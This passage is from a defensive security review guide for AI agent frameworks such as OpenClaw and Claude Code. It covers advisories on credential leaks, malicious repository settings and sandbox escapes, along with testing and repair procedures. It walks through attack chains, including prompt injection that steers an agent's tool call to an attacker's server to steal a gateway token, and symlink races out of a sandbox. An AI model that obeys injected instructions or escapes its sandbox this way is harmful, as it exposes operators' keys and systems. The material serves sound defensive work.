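The second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, involved MCP servers. A repository can list servers to start, with the command for each one, and Anthropic had already improved the warning about them. But the repository's settings file could turn on two settings that approved the servers in advance, so the researchers' command ran before they could read the warning. Since 22 September 2025, Claude Code has waited for the user's approval even when those settings are on. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes this CVE as a hooks flaw, which doesn't match the account of the researchers who found it.

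The third flaw, CVE-2026-21852, let the settings file redirect Claude Code's requests by changing their destination address, `ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL`, similar to the redirect in OpenClaw's MiniMax case. Donenfeld and Vanunu pointed the address at a tool for inspecting web traffic and saw several requests arrive before they had answered the trust question. Each request contained their full Anthropic key in readable form. A user could therefore expose a key just by starting Claude Code in a downloaded repository.

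Anthropic fixed this on 28 December 2025 by delaying all requests until the user has accepted the folder. HackerNoon lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. The researchers' account doesn't suggest that the fix stops repositories from setting the address, so a user who accepts a hostile repository could presumably still have the key stolen.

OpenClaw has also loaded code from a project without asking. Vulners' *GHSA-99QW-6MR3-36QR OpenClaw* describes how OpenClaw found and started plugins in the current workspace's `.openclaw/extensions/` folder, so a cloned repository could run code as soon as someone launched OpenClaw there. Vulners also lists a related flaw in automated setup, which could select a provider login that an untrusted workspace plugin had put in place of the real one. Even a perfect .env filter wouldn't have stopped either attack, so the reviewer should list everything the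 framework reads from a project at startup, including plugin folders and MCP settings.

### Four ways to handle a project's settings

A denylist causes users the least trouble because ordinary project variables keep working, but a harmful variable that nobody thought to list takes effect without warning. OpenClaw's operators have also faced some disruption, because those who kept a provider key only in a project's .env file must move it to one of the trusted sources for the agent to find it.

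An allowlist of harmless names fails safely because it blocks any name it omits. OpenClaw could use one for the agent's configuration edits because agents need to change only a few settings. But projects invent their own environment variable names, so a framework can't ship a complete list of the harmless ones. The operator would have to approve names for each project, and if they forgot one, the failure would look like a broken build.

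Ignoring the project's file is simpler. Nous Research's *Environment Variables Reference* says that its agent Hermes reads variables from the process environment and takes the user's secrets from `~/.hermes/.env`, which is outside any project. But a project then can't supply its own settings, so someone who uses a different provider account for each client has to switch accounts another way. Users may get around this by loading the project's file into their shell before starting the agent. If a stranger wrote that file, the framework then receives the stranger's values through the process environment, the source it trusts most.

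Asking the user first keeps shared settings convenient, but the three Claude Code flaws show that the prompt must describe what will happen, that the repository must not be able to answer it, and that nothing may run or connect before the user answers. Even then, people get used to accepting, and an automated build has nobody to ask. A project can also become unsafe after the user has trusted it. Donenfeld and Vanunu point out that an attacker can add a malicious settings file through a pull request, a proposed change to a project, and that reviewers rarely examine such files as closely as code.

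Anthropic's current rules limit how many questions users are asked, based on where a file came from. Its documentation says that permission rules in a committed settings file take effect only after the user trusts the workspace. Rules in the user's personal settings file apply at once unless Git tracks that file, because a tracked file may have come from someone else. Anthropic says organisations can also lock a variable's value centrally, because a value in their managed settings overrides the same variable in a project's settings.

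For a framework's own settings, ignoring the project's file is the best of these choices. There is seldom a good reason for a repository to set where the gateway sends its keys or finds its updates. The framework can still pass the project's variables to the commands it runs inside that project, in a separate environment that the gateway never reads. A hostile variable could still affect those commands, but they need isolation anyway, because a stranger's build can already run its own code.

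Kodathala proposes a further safeguard, a broker on another machine that holds the keys and uses them only after authorizing a tool call. Because the keys aren't on the agent's machine, changing an address there can't expose them. The design requires another trusted server, and the broker protects only calls that go through it. In Kodathala's tests with two agent programs, the models used the programs' built-in tools for sensitive actions and never called the broker's gateway while those tools were enabled.

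### Testing the filter

The test needs a separate installation with dummy keys, a server that records the requests it receives, and a folder with a .env file that the reviewer controls. The reviewer decides which variables to try by searching the framework's code, including installed plugins, for every place where it reads the environment. Any name that the code reads and the filter doesn't block needs an explanation. This search would have found `STATE_DIRECTORY`, which a list of known keys would have missed.

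The reviewer then starts the framework in the test folder and checks the following:

- An ordinary project variable should get through. If it doesn't, the framework may not have loaded the file at all, and the other results mean nothing.
- A provider key in the file should have no effect, whether the operator's own key is in the process environment, in their own .env file, in the configuration or missing.
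- A changed provider address should have no effect, and the recording server should receive nothing.
- The same variables should also fail when a request passes them to an approved command, unless the operator has allowed them.

If a framework asks before trusting a folder, the reviewer leaves the prompt unanswered for a minute and watches the recording server and the list of running programs. The reviewer then accepts, changes the project's settings, and restarts the framework to see whether it asks again.

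Other programs may read the same file under different rules. Docker Compose, which starts groups of containers, reads `OPENCLAW_WORKSPACE_DIR` from the .env file beside OpenClaw's supplied configuration to decide which host folder the container can access. OpenClaw's filter blocks that name in a workspace file but doesn't affect Compose, so the reviewer should check who can write to the folder where the operator starts the containers.

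## Checking where stored keys and tokens can leak, and what a leak opens up

An agent framework needs a key for the model provider and a token for each chat service, and its gateway has its own token. An attacker can steal these credentials with a hostile .env file, but an agent can also reveal them by reading a file, running a command or connecting to the wrong server. The harm depends on what the stolen credential unlocks, so the reviewer starts by listing each credential and what it gives access to.

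### Making an inventory of secrets

1. List every secret and every place that holds a copy. These places include the framework's configuration, its .env files, the settings of the service that starts the gateway, and the browsers and devices that connect to it. The inventory should contain names and locations, but never the secrets themselves.
2. Work out which processes can read each copy, from the file permissions and the operating system account that each process uses.
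3. Look up what each secret allows in the account that issued it, including its permissions, spending limit and expiry date.
4. Write down how to cancel and replace it, so that nobody has to work this out during an incident.

The table shows a typical result for an OpenClaw installation whose agent runs commands outside a sandbox, from the owner's own account.

| Secret | Where copies usually are | What can read it | What it unlocks |
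|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider key | Gateway's environment, `~/.openclaw/.env` or the configuration | Gateway, plugins, host commands | Model calls at the operator's expense |
| Chat bot token | Configuration or environment | Gateway, plugins, host commands | Sending messages as the bot and reading those it receives |
| Gateway token | Configuration or environment, and any browser that has logged in | Gateway, plugins, host commands, scripts in the web interface | Every operator scope |
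| Device token | The paired phone or computer | Programs in the same account on that device | The scopes approved for that device |
| SSH keys and cloud credentials | The owner's home folder | Plugins, host commands | Other servers and accounts |

An agent that answers questions about invoices doesn't need its owner's SSH keys, but its commands can read them because the agent runs under the owner's account. Running the agent under a separate account prevents this.

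The gateway token needs the most protection. Someone who holds it can loosen the sandbox and tool rules and then have the agent read the other secrets, so a leak of this token can expose everything in the table.

### How secrets leave the machine

To test for many leaks at once, a reviewer can set up a separate installation and replace each secret with a different dummy value. After using the framework for a while, the reviewer searches its logs, conversation records, error messages and outgoing requests for those values.

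The simplest way for a key to leak is for the agent to read the file that stores it. The agent usually runs under the same account as the framework, so the permissions that let OpenClaw load its .env file also let the agent read it. Once the agent has read a key, the key is in the prompt, so it goes to the model's provider, stays in the conversation record and may appear in a reply.

Blocking the file tool from certain paths helps only if shell commands are blocked from them too. OSV's *GHSA-xvhf-x56f-2hpp*, the wildcard flaw in OpenClaw's safe bins, is an example of what happens when they aren't.

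Commands also inherit any secrets in the gateway's environment unless the framework removes them first. To check this, the reviewer asks the agent to run a command that prints only the names of its environment variables. A program that searches text doesn't need a model key, so a key in that list is an unnecessary risk. Anyone who takes over the whole process gets every key in its environment, a risk Ruflo's users faced with their provider keys.

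A secret can remain in old logs long after developers have fixed the code that wrote it there. Suwansathit and colleagues give the example of OpenClaw, which wrote Telegram bot tokens to its log at the debug level, the most detailed one. Operators tend to turn on debug logging when something breaks, and may then paste the log into a public bug report. An operator who finds a token in an old log should replace the token as well as delete the log.

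Error messages can also leak credentials. Telegram's bot API puts the token in the URL of each request, so an error that quotes the failed URL reveals the token. A reviewer can provoke such errors by blocking the connection to each service. Both the log and the chat replies need checking, because people who can't see the log may be able to see the chat.

A framework can also send a credential to the wrong server. OSV's *GHSA-7vwx-582j-j332* (2026) describes how OpenClaw's optional Microsoft Teams extension could attach its bearer token when it retried a download. The extension used a list of domain endings to decide which servers could receive the token, and an ending can cover servers that belong to other people.

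OSV's *GHSA-9f4w-67g7-mqwv* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's setup program for remote gateways asked users whether to trust an address it had found. If they declined, the program still kept the address and sent gateway credentials there.

Checking the destination when the program attaches the credential would have stopped both flaws. Each secret should be stored with its allowed destination, and the program should check that the request's protocol, full host name and port match it before sending anything. It should repeat the check after a redirect, which can lead to a different address.

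### The gateway-token chain of February 2026

Suwansathit and colleagues reconstruct an attack that combines several OpenClaw flaws repaired in February 2026:

1. A stranger's text gets the model to make a tool call that names the stranger's server as the gateway address.
2. OpenClaw connects to that server and presents its gateway token during the opening exchange, so the stranger gets the token even if nothing else works.
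3. The stranger connects to the real gateway with the token and counts as an operator.
4. Through a method for relaying commands to the machine that runs them, the stranger adds programs to that machine's list of approved commands.
5. The next request to run one of those programs succeeds, with the full rights of the account on that machine.

The paper labels the address flaw GHSA-g8p2 and the approval flaw GHSA-gv46, but the official records under those numbers describe different flaws. The commit the paper cites for the address flaw belongs to OSV's *GHSA-g6q9-8fvw-f7rf* (2026), and OSV's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) covers the same flaw.

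*GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (OSV, 2026) describes a token leak in OpenClaw's web interface. The page took a gateway address from a link and sent its stored token there as soon as it loaded, so the user only had to click the link. The attack worked even if the gateway listened only on its own machine, because the victim's browser could reach both the attacker's server and the gateway. The page now asks the user to confirm a new address.

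Averlon's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* explains that a caller could mark a command as already approved by adding internal fields to a request, and the machine running the command accepted those fields. The official GHSA-gv46 therefore doesn't involve the approval list either. NVD's *CVE-2026-28466* lists developers' workstations and automated build machines as possible targets.

| Flaw | Official number | CVSS 3.1 score | Fixed in |
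|---|---|---|---|
| Web interface sends its token to an address in a link | GHSA-g8p2, CVE-2026-25253 | 8.8 | 2026.1.29 |
| Agent tool connects to any gateway address | GHSA-g6q9, CVE-2026-26322 | 7.6 | 2026.2.14 |
| Caller marks their own command as approved | GHSA-gv46, CVE-2026-28466 | 9.9 | 2026.2.14 |

A reviewer who tested only the paper's numbered flaws would miss the agent tool's address check and the protection of the approval list. The paper identifies the approval-list fix by its commit, 01b3226, so it is better to look for that commit.

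The evidence that the agent tool sent the token is weaker than the paper suggests. OSV's record for that flaw mentions only outbound connections, which a caller could use to find which machines on a private network respond. Suwansathit and colleagues infer the theft from how OpenClaw's gateway client opens a connection. GitLab's *GHSA-grc3-2j34-p6gm* (2026) makes their account more plausible, because the maintainers confirmed in that case that a similar route sent gateway credentials to a local address chosen by the model.

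The paper also calls the result "unauthenticated" control of the host, which needs qualifying. OSV notes that usually only operators and trusted automation can make these tool calls, so a stranger has to influence the model through something it reads. To use the token, the stranger also has to reach the gateway, which by default listens only on its own machine.

### Why the flaws added up, and what would have stopped them

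Severity scores rate each flaw separately, with its preconditions taken as met. The score for GHSA-gv46 is based on an attacker who already has a gateway credential, which makes the flaw look like a problem among trusted people. But the address flaw could give a stranger that credential, and neither flaw's score reflects this combined risk.

Suwansathit and colleagues rate the flaws in their chain as moderate or high. But GitLab's *GHSA-gv46-4xfq-jv58* (2026) gives the flaw officially listed under that number a severity score of 9.9, and Averlon gives it 10. The chain is therefore weak evidence that minor flaws add up to a critical one. It does show that an attacker can use a leaked token to exploit a flaw limited to token holders.

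Checking the address before connecting would have broken this chain, because every later step needs the stolen token. OpenClaw's developers added such a check in version 2026.2.14. The tool now connects only to the local machine on the gateway's configured port or to the remote gateway the operator has configured.

Protecting the approval list alone would not have been enough. According to OSV's record of the web-interface flaw, anyone holding a full gateway token can still change the sandbox and tool policies. Before version 2026.2.14, they could also have marked a command as approved without changing the list.

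The shared policy check that Suwansathit and colleagues propose wouldn't have been enough either, because it wouldn't detect a thief who connects from outside with a genuine operator token.

The approval repairs still matter, because a token can also leak through a log or a lost laptop. For GHSA-gv46, the gateway now removes approval fields that a caller sends and restores them only if they match a recorded approval for the same request and device. Averlon also recommends replacing gateway credentials after a suspected leak. Operators who don't need remote commands can block those commands at the gateway.

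The address check did not cover every route, and the flaw in GHSA-grc3 remained until version 2026.5.2, more than two months after the agent tool was fixed. A reviewer who finds one place where a caller or the model can set an address should search the code for every other place that attaches the same credential.

### Claw Chain

The security company Cyera reported four more OpenClaw flaws to the maintainers in April 2026 and published them on 15 May. Cyera's *Claw Chain* (2026) describes an attacker who already runs code, perhaps through a malicious plugin or a prompt injection, inside OpenShell, a sandbox that OpenClaw supports. The attacker then reads secrets, gains the owner's rights and makes a lasting change to the host.

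OSV's *GHSA-5h3g-6xhh-rg6p* (2026) and *GHSA-wppj-c6mr-83jj* (2026) describe timing flaws in how OpenClaw read and wrote files, respectively. OpenClaw checked that a path was inside the permitted folder and then used the path in a separate step, so an attacker could replace the file in between with a symbolic link to a location outside the folder. For reads, OpenClaw now opens the file first, checks the opened file's actual location, and only then returns its contents.

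The developers had repaired the same mistake in another sandbox component about three weeks earlier. Averlon's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* dates that fix to version 2026.3.31.

GCVE's *GHSA-X3H8-JRGH-P8JX* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's command allowlist. A heredoc is a block of text inside a shell command, and the shell may replace variable names in it with their values. The allowlist didn't account for this, so a command that looked harmless at approval could print an API key from the environment. Unlike Cyera's, the advisory's text doesn't mention credentials, but its classification of the flaw as exposure of sensitive information supports Cyera's reading.

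The remaining flaw, GHSA-r6xh-pqhr-v4xh, let a program on the same machine present itself as acting for the owner by setting a request header. According to Corgea, OpenClaw now issues separate tokens for owners and others, and uses only the token to determine whether the caller is an owner.

| Flaw | Cyera's score | Advisory's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reading outside the sandbox folder | 7.7 | 6.8 (CVSS 4.0) |
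| Hidden shell expansion | 8.8 | Moderate |
| Self-declared owner | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| Writing outside the sandbox folder | 9.6 | 5.3 (CVSS 3.1), 6.0 (CVSS 4.0) |

The two sources disagree most about file writes. OSV rates them as a difficult attack that harms only integrity, while Cyera emphasises what the attacker could do afterwards, such as changing the configuration. Cyera sells data security products and so benefits from dramatic findings, but writing to certain configuration files could do much more harm than the 5.3 score suggests.

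The February attack depended on a single stolen token. In Claw Chain, an attacker with code running in the sandbox can separately read files, claim owner rights and write files, so blocking one of these would not have stopped the others. Keeping the attacker's code out of the sandbox would have stopped all three, but sandboxes exist because that sometimes fails.

Cyera links the four flaws as steps in one attack, but the advisories describe them separately. None of the advisories establishes that code in an OpenShell sandbox can reach the local service that trusted the owner header. A reviewer can test this by trying to connect to that service from inside the sandbox.

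Version 2026.4.22 fixes all four. Cyera advises operators of older versions to assume that any credential OpenClaw could access may have leaked and to replace it, since a stolen key still works after an upgrade.

### How often keys leak

Studies of agent frameworks mostly count opportunities for a leak rather than stolen keys. Santra and colleagues, for example, counted code paths that could expose credentials, and Liu and colleagues counted skills with patterns that could send data out.

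Counts of exposed servers are even less direct evidence of leaks, because a reachable server hasn't necessarily revealed anything. For May 2026, Cyera reports about 65,000 public OpenClaw servers based on the search engine Shodan and about 180,000 based on ZoomEye.

Each working installation of a backdoored LiteLLM build could have exposed several keys, because LiteLLM holds keys for many providers. Kodathala cites a report that such builds received about 47,000 downloads in the three hours they were available. That figure doesn't show how many copies anyone ran, and automated systems often download the same package repeatedly.

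For a single installation, the providers' usage records are better evidence than any of these figures, because they may show calls that the operator didn't make.

### Secret managers and narrower tokens

A secret manager is a service that stores keys in encrypted form and releases them to programs that prove their identity. It keeps keys out of project folders and backups, records who fetched them, and makes replacing them easier. But the framework still holds a key in memory while using it, where a plugin in the same process can read it. A hostile command may also be able to request the key from the manager using the framework's identity.

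Short-lived tokens limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one. They help most when someone finds a leaked token later, for example in an old log. An attacker who still controls the agent's process can take the next token.

Giving a token narrow permissions limits what a thief can do with it. A separate provider key for the agent, with a low spending limit, takes little effort to set up and makes unusual use easier to spot. But the code that accepts a token has to enforce its permissions. According to Averlon, a device token with only `operator.write` was enough to exploit GHSA-gv46 and run any command on a connected machine.

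### Keeping keys on another machine

A stronger defence is to keep the keys away from the agent, as Kodathala's broker does. An attacker who hijacks the agent can then misuse the broker while they control the agent, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

The broker is part of a system called aiAuthZ. Its gateway runs on a machine for which the agent has no login, and handles a request as follows:

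1. The user's program signs each message with a secret key belonging to that user. The signature covers the user, the session, the content, the time and a number that can be used only once.
2. The aiAuthZ gateway checks the signature, refuses a message whose timestamp is more than five minutes off or whose number it has seen before, and records the sender as the session's active user.
3. When the model makes a tool call, the agent's software sends the call to the gateway with the identifier of the user's latest message. If the call needs a secret, it contains only the secret's name.
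4. The gateway checks whether that user's role permits the tool, whether the arguments are acceptable, and whether the user's group has reached its rate limit.
5. If the call passes, the gateway replaces the name with the real secret and forwards the call. It logs the decision either way.

The last step requires an optional forwarding component. By default, aiAuthZ only returns a decision and the agent's software makes the call, so operators have to turn forwarding on to keep keys off the agent's machine.

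In the main experiment, Kodathala gave 15 language models eight attack scenarios and ran each scenario five times. A model passed a scenario only if it never made the dangerous call. The 14 models that completed the set passed between 38% and 100% of the scenarios. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this is expected when the policy already denies those tools to the caller.

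A more informative comparison used nine case studies from *Agents of Chaos*. The full aiAuthZ design blocked all nine, while a version that checked only the arguments blocked four. In the other five, an impostor used a tool that the owner also needed, so the gateway had to check who was making the request. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison shows what the identity check adds, but not how aiAuthZ compares with other products.

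On banking tasks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but the attacks had already failed on both models without any defence. The gateway also refused a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the models' success on ordinary tasks fell from 100% to 80%.

Kodathala reports an added delay of at most 0.03 milliseconds. That can't include the trip to another machine, which usually takes longer by itself. Even with that trip, the total delay would be small compared with the seconds a model needs to answer.

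None of these experiments tested the part that holds the keys. Kodathala connected aiAuthZ to a real OpenClaw installation and showed that it denied a shell command from someone who wasn't the owner, but did not test whether an attacker on the agent's machine could obtain a secret. The argument for key protection therefore rests on the design, and is good as long as no other copy of the key remains on that machine. The reviewer can use the inventory to check this.

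The design has other limits:

- If the owner asks the agent to read a hostile page, the injected instructions act with the owner's rights. Only the rules on arguments and rates restrict them.
- An agent that keeps its own shell and web tools can bypass the gateway. Kodathala provides a program that looks for such tools in the configuration, and a network setup in which the gateway is the agent's only route out.
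- Anyone who takes over the gateway's machine gets every key it holds, so the operator has to protect that machine better than the agent's.

The design also doesn't cover every credential. It handles tool calls, but the framework calls the language model separately and needs a provider key for that. A model gateway such as LiteLLM can hold that key and give the agent a restricted one. OpenClaw's own gateway token has to stay with OpenClaw and its clients, so moving every other key elsewhere would not have stopped the February attack from stealing it. To prevent that theft, OpenClaw still has to check the address before it connects.

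## Ranking flaws, fixing them and showing that the fix is complete

A review usually turns up more flaws than an operator can deal with in a day. Severity scores alone are not enough to decide which to fix first, because published scores for a single flaw can differ by almost three points and often leave out the conditions that matter most to a particular installation.

### Why one flaw has several scores

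The table compares the ratings of three OpenClaw flaws. The first two are in how OpenClaw matches commands against the exec allowlist, and the third let a project's .env file change OpenClaw's own settings.

| Flaw | Score | CVSS version | Attack as rated | Harm as rated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-32973 | 9.8 | 3.1 | Over the network, no login | High loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability |
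| CVE-2026-32973 | 8.8 | 4.0 | Over the network, no login | High loss of integrity and availability only |
| CVE-2026-32973 | 6.9 | 4.0 | Over the network, no login | Low loss of integrity only |
| CVE-2026-62229 | 8.8 | 3.x | Probably over the network, by a logged-in caller | Probably high in all three |
| CVE-2026-62229 | 7.7 | 4.0 | Over the network, by a logged-in caller, under a special condition | High in all three |
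| CVE-2026-43531 | 8.8 | 3.1 | Over the network, by a logged-in caller | High in all three |
| CVE-2026-43531 | 6.8 | 4.0 | On the local machine, no login, with a user's help | High loss of integrity only |

VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.11* (2026) gives both of the higher scores for CVE-2026-32973, but one is based on a high loss of confidentiality and the other on none. The project's own advisory, recorded by OSV, rates the attack as equally easy but its impact as only a small loss of integrity. The harm depends on which program the faulty pattern lets through, so each analyst had to assume one. None of the three scores reflects the main precondition, that a suitable program must already exist at a path the pattern wrongly matches.

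The gap between the scores of 7.7 and 8.8 for CVE-2026-62229 is probably due to the CVSS version used. Under CVSS 4.0, VulnCheck rated the attack as needing a special condition, which lowers the score to 7.7. CVSS 3.1 has no separate rating for such conditions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62229* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, also lists a CVSS 3.1 score of 8.8. That is the score for a simple network attack by a logged-in caller with high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it doesn't seem to account for the condition.

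The two scores for CVE-2026-43531 are based on different attacks. The higher score is for an attack over the network by someone with an account, with no action needed from anyone else. The lower score is for an attack that requires the operator to start OpenClaw in a folder containing a malicious file, which fits the flaw better. But the lower score is also based on no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with a flaw that could change which program OpenClaw starts as its browser.

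Operators used to get a second severity score from NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database. In April 2026, NIST stopped routinely adding its own score to flaws that the submitting organisation had already scored (NIST, 2026). Submissions had risen 263% between 2020 and 2025. Both CVE-2026-43531 and CVE-2026-62229 were published after the change.

A second opinion would not have settled every disagreement. In March 2026, NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for VulnCheck* (2026) gave VulnCheck an alignment score of 88.1%, based on comparing its individual ratings with NIST's. In one case, VulnCheck rated a local attack as needing no privileges, while NIST thought a local attacker would normally need some.

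### Ranking three flaws for one installation

A more useful ranking starts with who can reach the flaw, whether the installation has the configuration the flaw requires, and what an attacker can do after exploiting it.

| Flaw | Who can reach it | Configuration it needs | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-43531 | Anyone who can write a project's .env file | OpenClaw starts in that project's folder | Changes to update sources, the gateway address or the browser program |
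| CVE-2026-62229 | A lower-trust caller with a login | The affected matching feature is on, plus an unspecified condition | Actions beyond the caller's authorization |
| CVE-2026-32973 | Anyone who can get the agent to propose a command | An allowlist is in use and a suitable program exists at a wrongly matched path | That program, with the rights of the account that runs it |

In a hypothetical setup, a developer runs OpenClaw 2026.3.8 on a laptop and starts it in repositories downloaded from strangers. The allowlist contains a few programs in a folder that only an administrator can change. One colleague can connect with limited rights.

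CVE-2026-43531 ranks first on this laptop. Any repository's author can reach it without an account, and the changed settings could make OpenClaw run the author's code. CVE-2026-62229 ranks second because only the colleague, or someone using the colleague's login, has the access described in the record. The flaw's mechanism is unpublished, so the developer can't rule it out by reading the allowlist. CVE-2026-32973 ranks last, despite its score of 9.8, because an attacker can't put a program in the protected folder.

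The two pattern flaws would instead rank first for an office gateway that always starts in the same protected folder and has an allowlist covering part of a shared workspace. Under OpenClaw's default command policy, neither matters much, but only because the agent can already run any command.

A flaw should rank higher if there is evidence that attackers have exploited it. CISA found no exploitation of CVE-2026-32973 when it assessed the flaw on 30 March, but that is weak evidence about later months.

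Version 2026.5.18 fixes all three flaws, so the developer needs only one upgrade. The ranking still helps the developer decide what to switch off before upgrading and which fix to test first. Here, the developer should immediately stop launching OpenClaw in strangers' folders.

### Duplicate records and doubtful version numbers

A reviewer has to identify duplicate records before counting or ranking flaws. OSV's *GHSA-r2c6-8jc8-g32w* (2026), for example, is a withdrawn duplicate of the advisory about the web interface sending its token to an address in a link. It is listed under the package `clawdbot`, one of OpenClaw's earlier names.

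Other sites may still show a withdrawn notice as if it were a new warning. Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory*, for example, shows one about device pairing with a critical score of 9.8. But a withdrawn notice can still describe a real flaw. GitLab's *Duplicate Advisory* (2026) describes one that let a caller with only write scope reach administrator-level Telegram settings and create scheduled jobs. The project withdrew that notice as a duplicate, but the flaw remains on record as GHSA-767m-xrhc-fxm7. The reviewer should follow the link to the original notice and rank that.

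Records also differ on which version contains a fix. For the missing scope check on `/v1/models`, OSV's copy of the advisory lists 2026.3.24 as the fixed version, but Snyk's *Incorrect Authorization Affecting openclaw package* (2026) lists 2026.3.28-beta.1. OSV's release list has nothing between those versions, so Snyk apparently treats 2026.3.24 as still vulnerable.

The patch link in VulnCheck's *CVE-2026-35619* (2026) leads to the same vulnerable commit that OSV's record lists as a fix, so it doesn't resolve the disagreement. Requiring the stable release 2026.3.28 or later satisfies both version claims. Anyone who has to stay on 2026.3.24 should test the route.

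Sometimes the version named as the fix may not exist as a release. OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.25* (2026) gives 2026.3.25 as the fix for plugin routes that granted administrator scope to every caller. OSV's release list doesn't include that version, but the list has gaps. The number may mean "anything after 2026.3.24", so the operator has to look for the next available release.

### Repairs that last

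When several routes lead to the same action, developers can send them all through one authorization check. The advisory for the model-list flaw, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-31837*, recommends this to "prevent policy drift", where the rules on different routes gradually diverge. Suwansathit and colleagues propose the same approach for chat channels. Their proposal includes one shared interface for verifying webhooks and a set of tests that every channel must pass. They argue that these tests would have exposed the Telnyx, Telegram and Twilio flaws before release.

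Moving to a shared check requires rewriting routes that already work, and a mistake in the shared code affects every route. The check also needs the right information about the caller. OpenClaw's synthetic administrator client passed a central scope check because the check never received the real caller's rights.

Refusing by default protects against cases nobody anticipated. OpenClaw's filter for the environment variables that accompany commands lacked this protection. According to OSV's *OpenClaw < 2026.6.6 Authentication Bypass via Environment Filtering* (2026), the filter could miss variables that language interpreters read at startup, a flaw scored at 8.7. The developers had already fixed other gaps in the handling of such variables in March and April.

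Refusal by default stops legitimate work whenever someone needs a name that isn't on the list. If this happens often, operators may add a wildcard to end the interruptions, which removes the protection. The approach therefore works best for short, stable lists, such as the settings an agent may edit.

Developers can also remove the unsafe code. Suwansathit and colleagues observe that most of the channel repairs they examined did this instead of adding security mechanisms. Outside the channels, OpenClaw's code for outgoing messages used to accept a gateway address from its caller. The repair discards that address on the affected paths and uses the configured one, so an attacker has no address check to bypass.

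Removing a feature can break existing installations, which is why ending Telegram username matching required a conversion tool. Removal also isn't possible when users need the feature. For example, OpenClaw had to keep accepting container settings, so it needed a substantial new check.

Whichever repair the developers choose, they have to look for the same mistake elsewhere. OpenClaw needed five repairs for scopes that callers declared for themselves and eight for settings in a project's .env file. A practical way to search is to write the broken rule as a sentence, such as "a caller may not choose where the gateway's token goes", and examine all the code it applies to.

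In February, OpenClaw's developers applied that rule to both the outgoing-message code and the agent's gateway tool, but a similar route remained open until May. Searching for such routes takes time, produces false leads, and can't prove that none remain. It is still worthwhile because each published fix gives attackers the same starting point, and at least one researcher has automated the search.

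### Testing whether a fix is complete

A complete fix closes the flaw on every route, still lets authorized users use the feature, and works on installations configured before the fix. Each of these requirements needs its own test.

The basic test should fail on the last vulnerable release and pass on the repaired one. If it passes on both, it isn't testing the flaw. The reviewer should use the same configuration for both runs, because a changed setting could explain the different results.

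Passing this test shows only that the known attack no longer works. OpenClaw's developers added tests for both mistakes in CVE-2026-32973, covering letter case and the `?` wildcard, but had to fix another pattern-matching flaw, CVE-2026-62229, in May. The public description of that flaw is too vague to write a test from. Until reviewers compare the code in the two releases, they can confirm only that the installed version is the one said to contain the fix.

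The route test needs one caller who should fail and one who should succeed. For the model list, the expected results are:

| Route | Caller with only `operator.approvals` | Caller with only `operator.read` |
|---|---|---|
| WebSocket `models.list` | Refused | Accepted |
| HTTP `/v1/models` | Refused | Accepted |
| HTTP `/v1/models/:id`, for one model | Refused | Accepted |

The tests suggested in the advisory cover three of these six results. They omit the WebSocket refusal, which already worked, and both results for the single-model route, even though the suggested repair includes that route. Tests for the other three results would take little work to add and would catch a repair that fixed one HTTP route but left the other open.

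In the last test, the reviewer starts the repaired release with a copy of a configuration from before the fix, including an entry that relied on the flawed behaviour. The release may convert the entry, ignore it or still apply it. If it still applies the entry, the repair protects new installations but leaves existing ones exposed.

When someone approves one BusyBox command, OpenClaw no longer adds BusyBox itself to the list of saved command approvals, but an entry saved by an older version may still be there. Somebody has to check such entries by hand, along with any Telegram IDs converted from usernames.

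### Repairing a running installation

If there are signs of a break-in, the operator should contain it before upgrading. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* recommends stopping the gateway, making it listen only on its own machine, disabling risky chats and removing any wildcard that admits everyone. The operator should also copy the logs at this point, because OpenClaw keeps them under `/tmp` by default and many systems clear that folder when they restart.

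The rest of the work can follow this order:

1. Record the present state. OpenClaw's *Gateway exposure runbook* lists what to note, including the gateway's address, login method, enabled channels, tool rules and the credentials each agent can use.
2. Upgrade OpenClaw and any separately installed plugins to releases that contain every necessary fix. Restart the gateway and confirm which version is running.
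3. Switch off endpoints, channels, plugins and remote commands that nobody uses.
4. Give users who don't trust each other separate gateways.
5. Replace credentials that may have leaked, starting with the gateway's token or password, then those of remote clients, chat services and model providers.
6. Read the gateway's logs and the agents' conversation records for unfamiliar callers, tool calls and configuration changes.
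7. Look for anything an attacker could have left behind.
8. Run `openclaw security audit --deep` again, then confirm that an authorized person can connect and an unauthorized sender can't.

For an exposed gateway, OpenClaw suggests starting with a configuration that listens only locally, blocks all shell commands and gives agents only messaging tools. The operator then loosens one setting at a time, so it is easier to see which change created a problem. However, the command block can interrupt useful work because it also stops harmless diagnostic commands.

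Upgrading before the final replacement of keys matters because, before version 2026.3.31, replacing a device's token didn't close connections that were already open. An intruder using the old token could therefore stay connected after the operator thought the intruder was locked out. This flaw is listed in GitLab's database as GHSA-rfqg-qgf8-xr9x. Some credential changes also need a restart to take effect, including changes to a gateway password supplied through an environment variable.

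New keys don't help if the attacker can still read them. After a confirmed host compromise, the safest course is to rebuild the machine from trusted software and then replace the credentials.

An upgrade doesn't undo changes that an attacker made through the old flaw. OpenClaw recommends checking the gateway's network and login settings, message policies, elevated tools and plugins. The operator should also inspect scheduled jobs, paired devices, command approvals and the agent's memory files. An automated audit may miss a planted scheduled job or an extra paired phone if it looks like something the owner could have created. *ZoneClaw* (2026) proposes separating an agent's memory into zones to counter attacks that persist there.

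If an upgrade goes wrong, reinstalling the old release reopens the flaw, and restoring an old configuration may bring back an attacker's settings. OpenClaw's rollback plan instead limits the gateway to local connections, turns off direct messages and blocks shell commands while the operator investigates.

### How long an upgrade can wait

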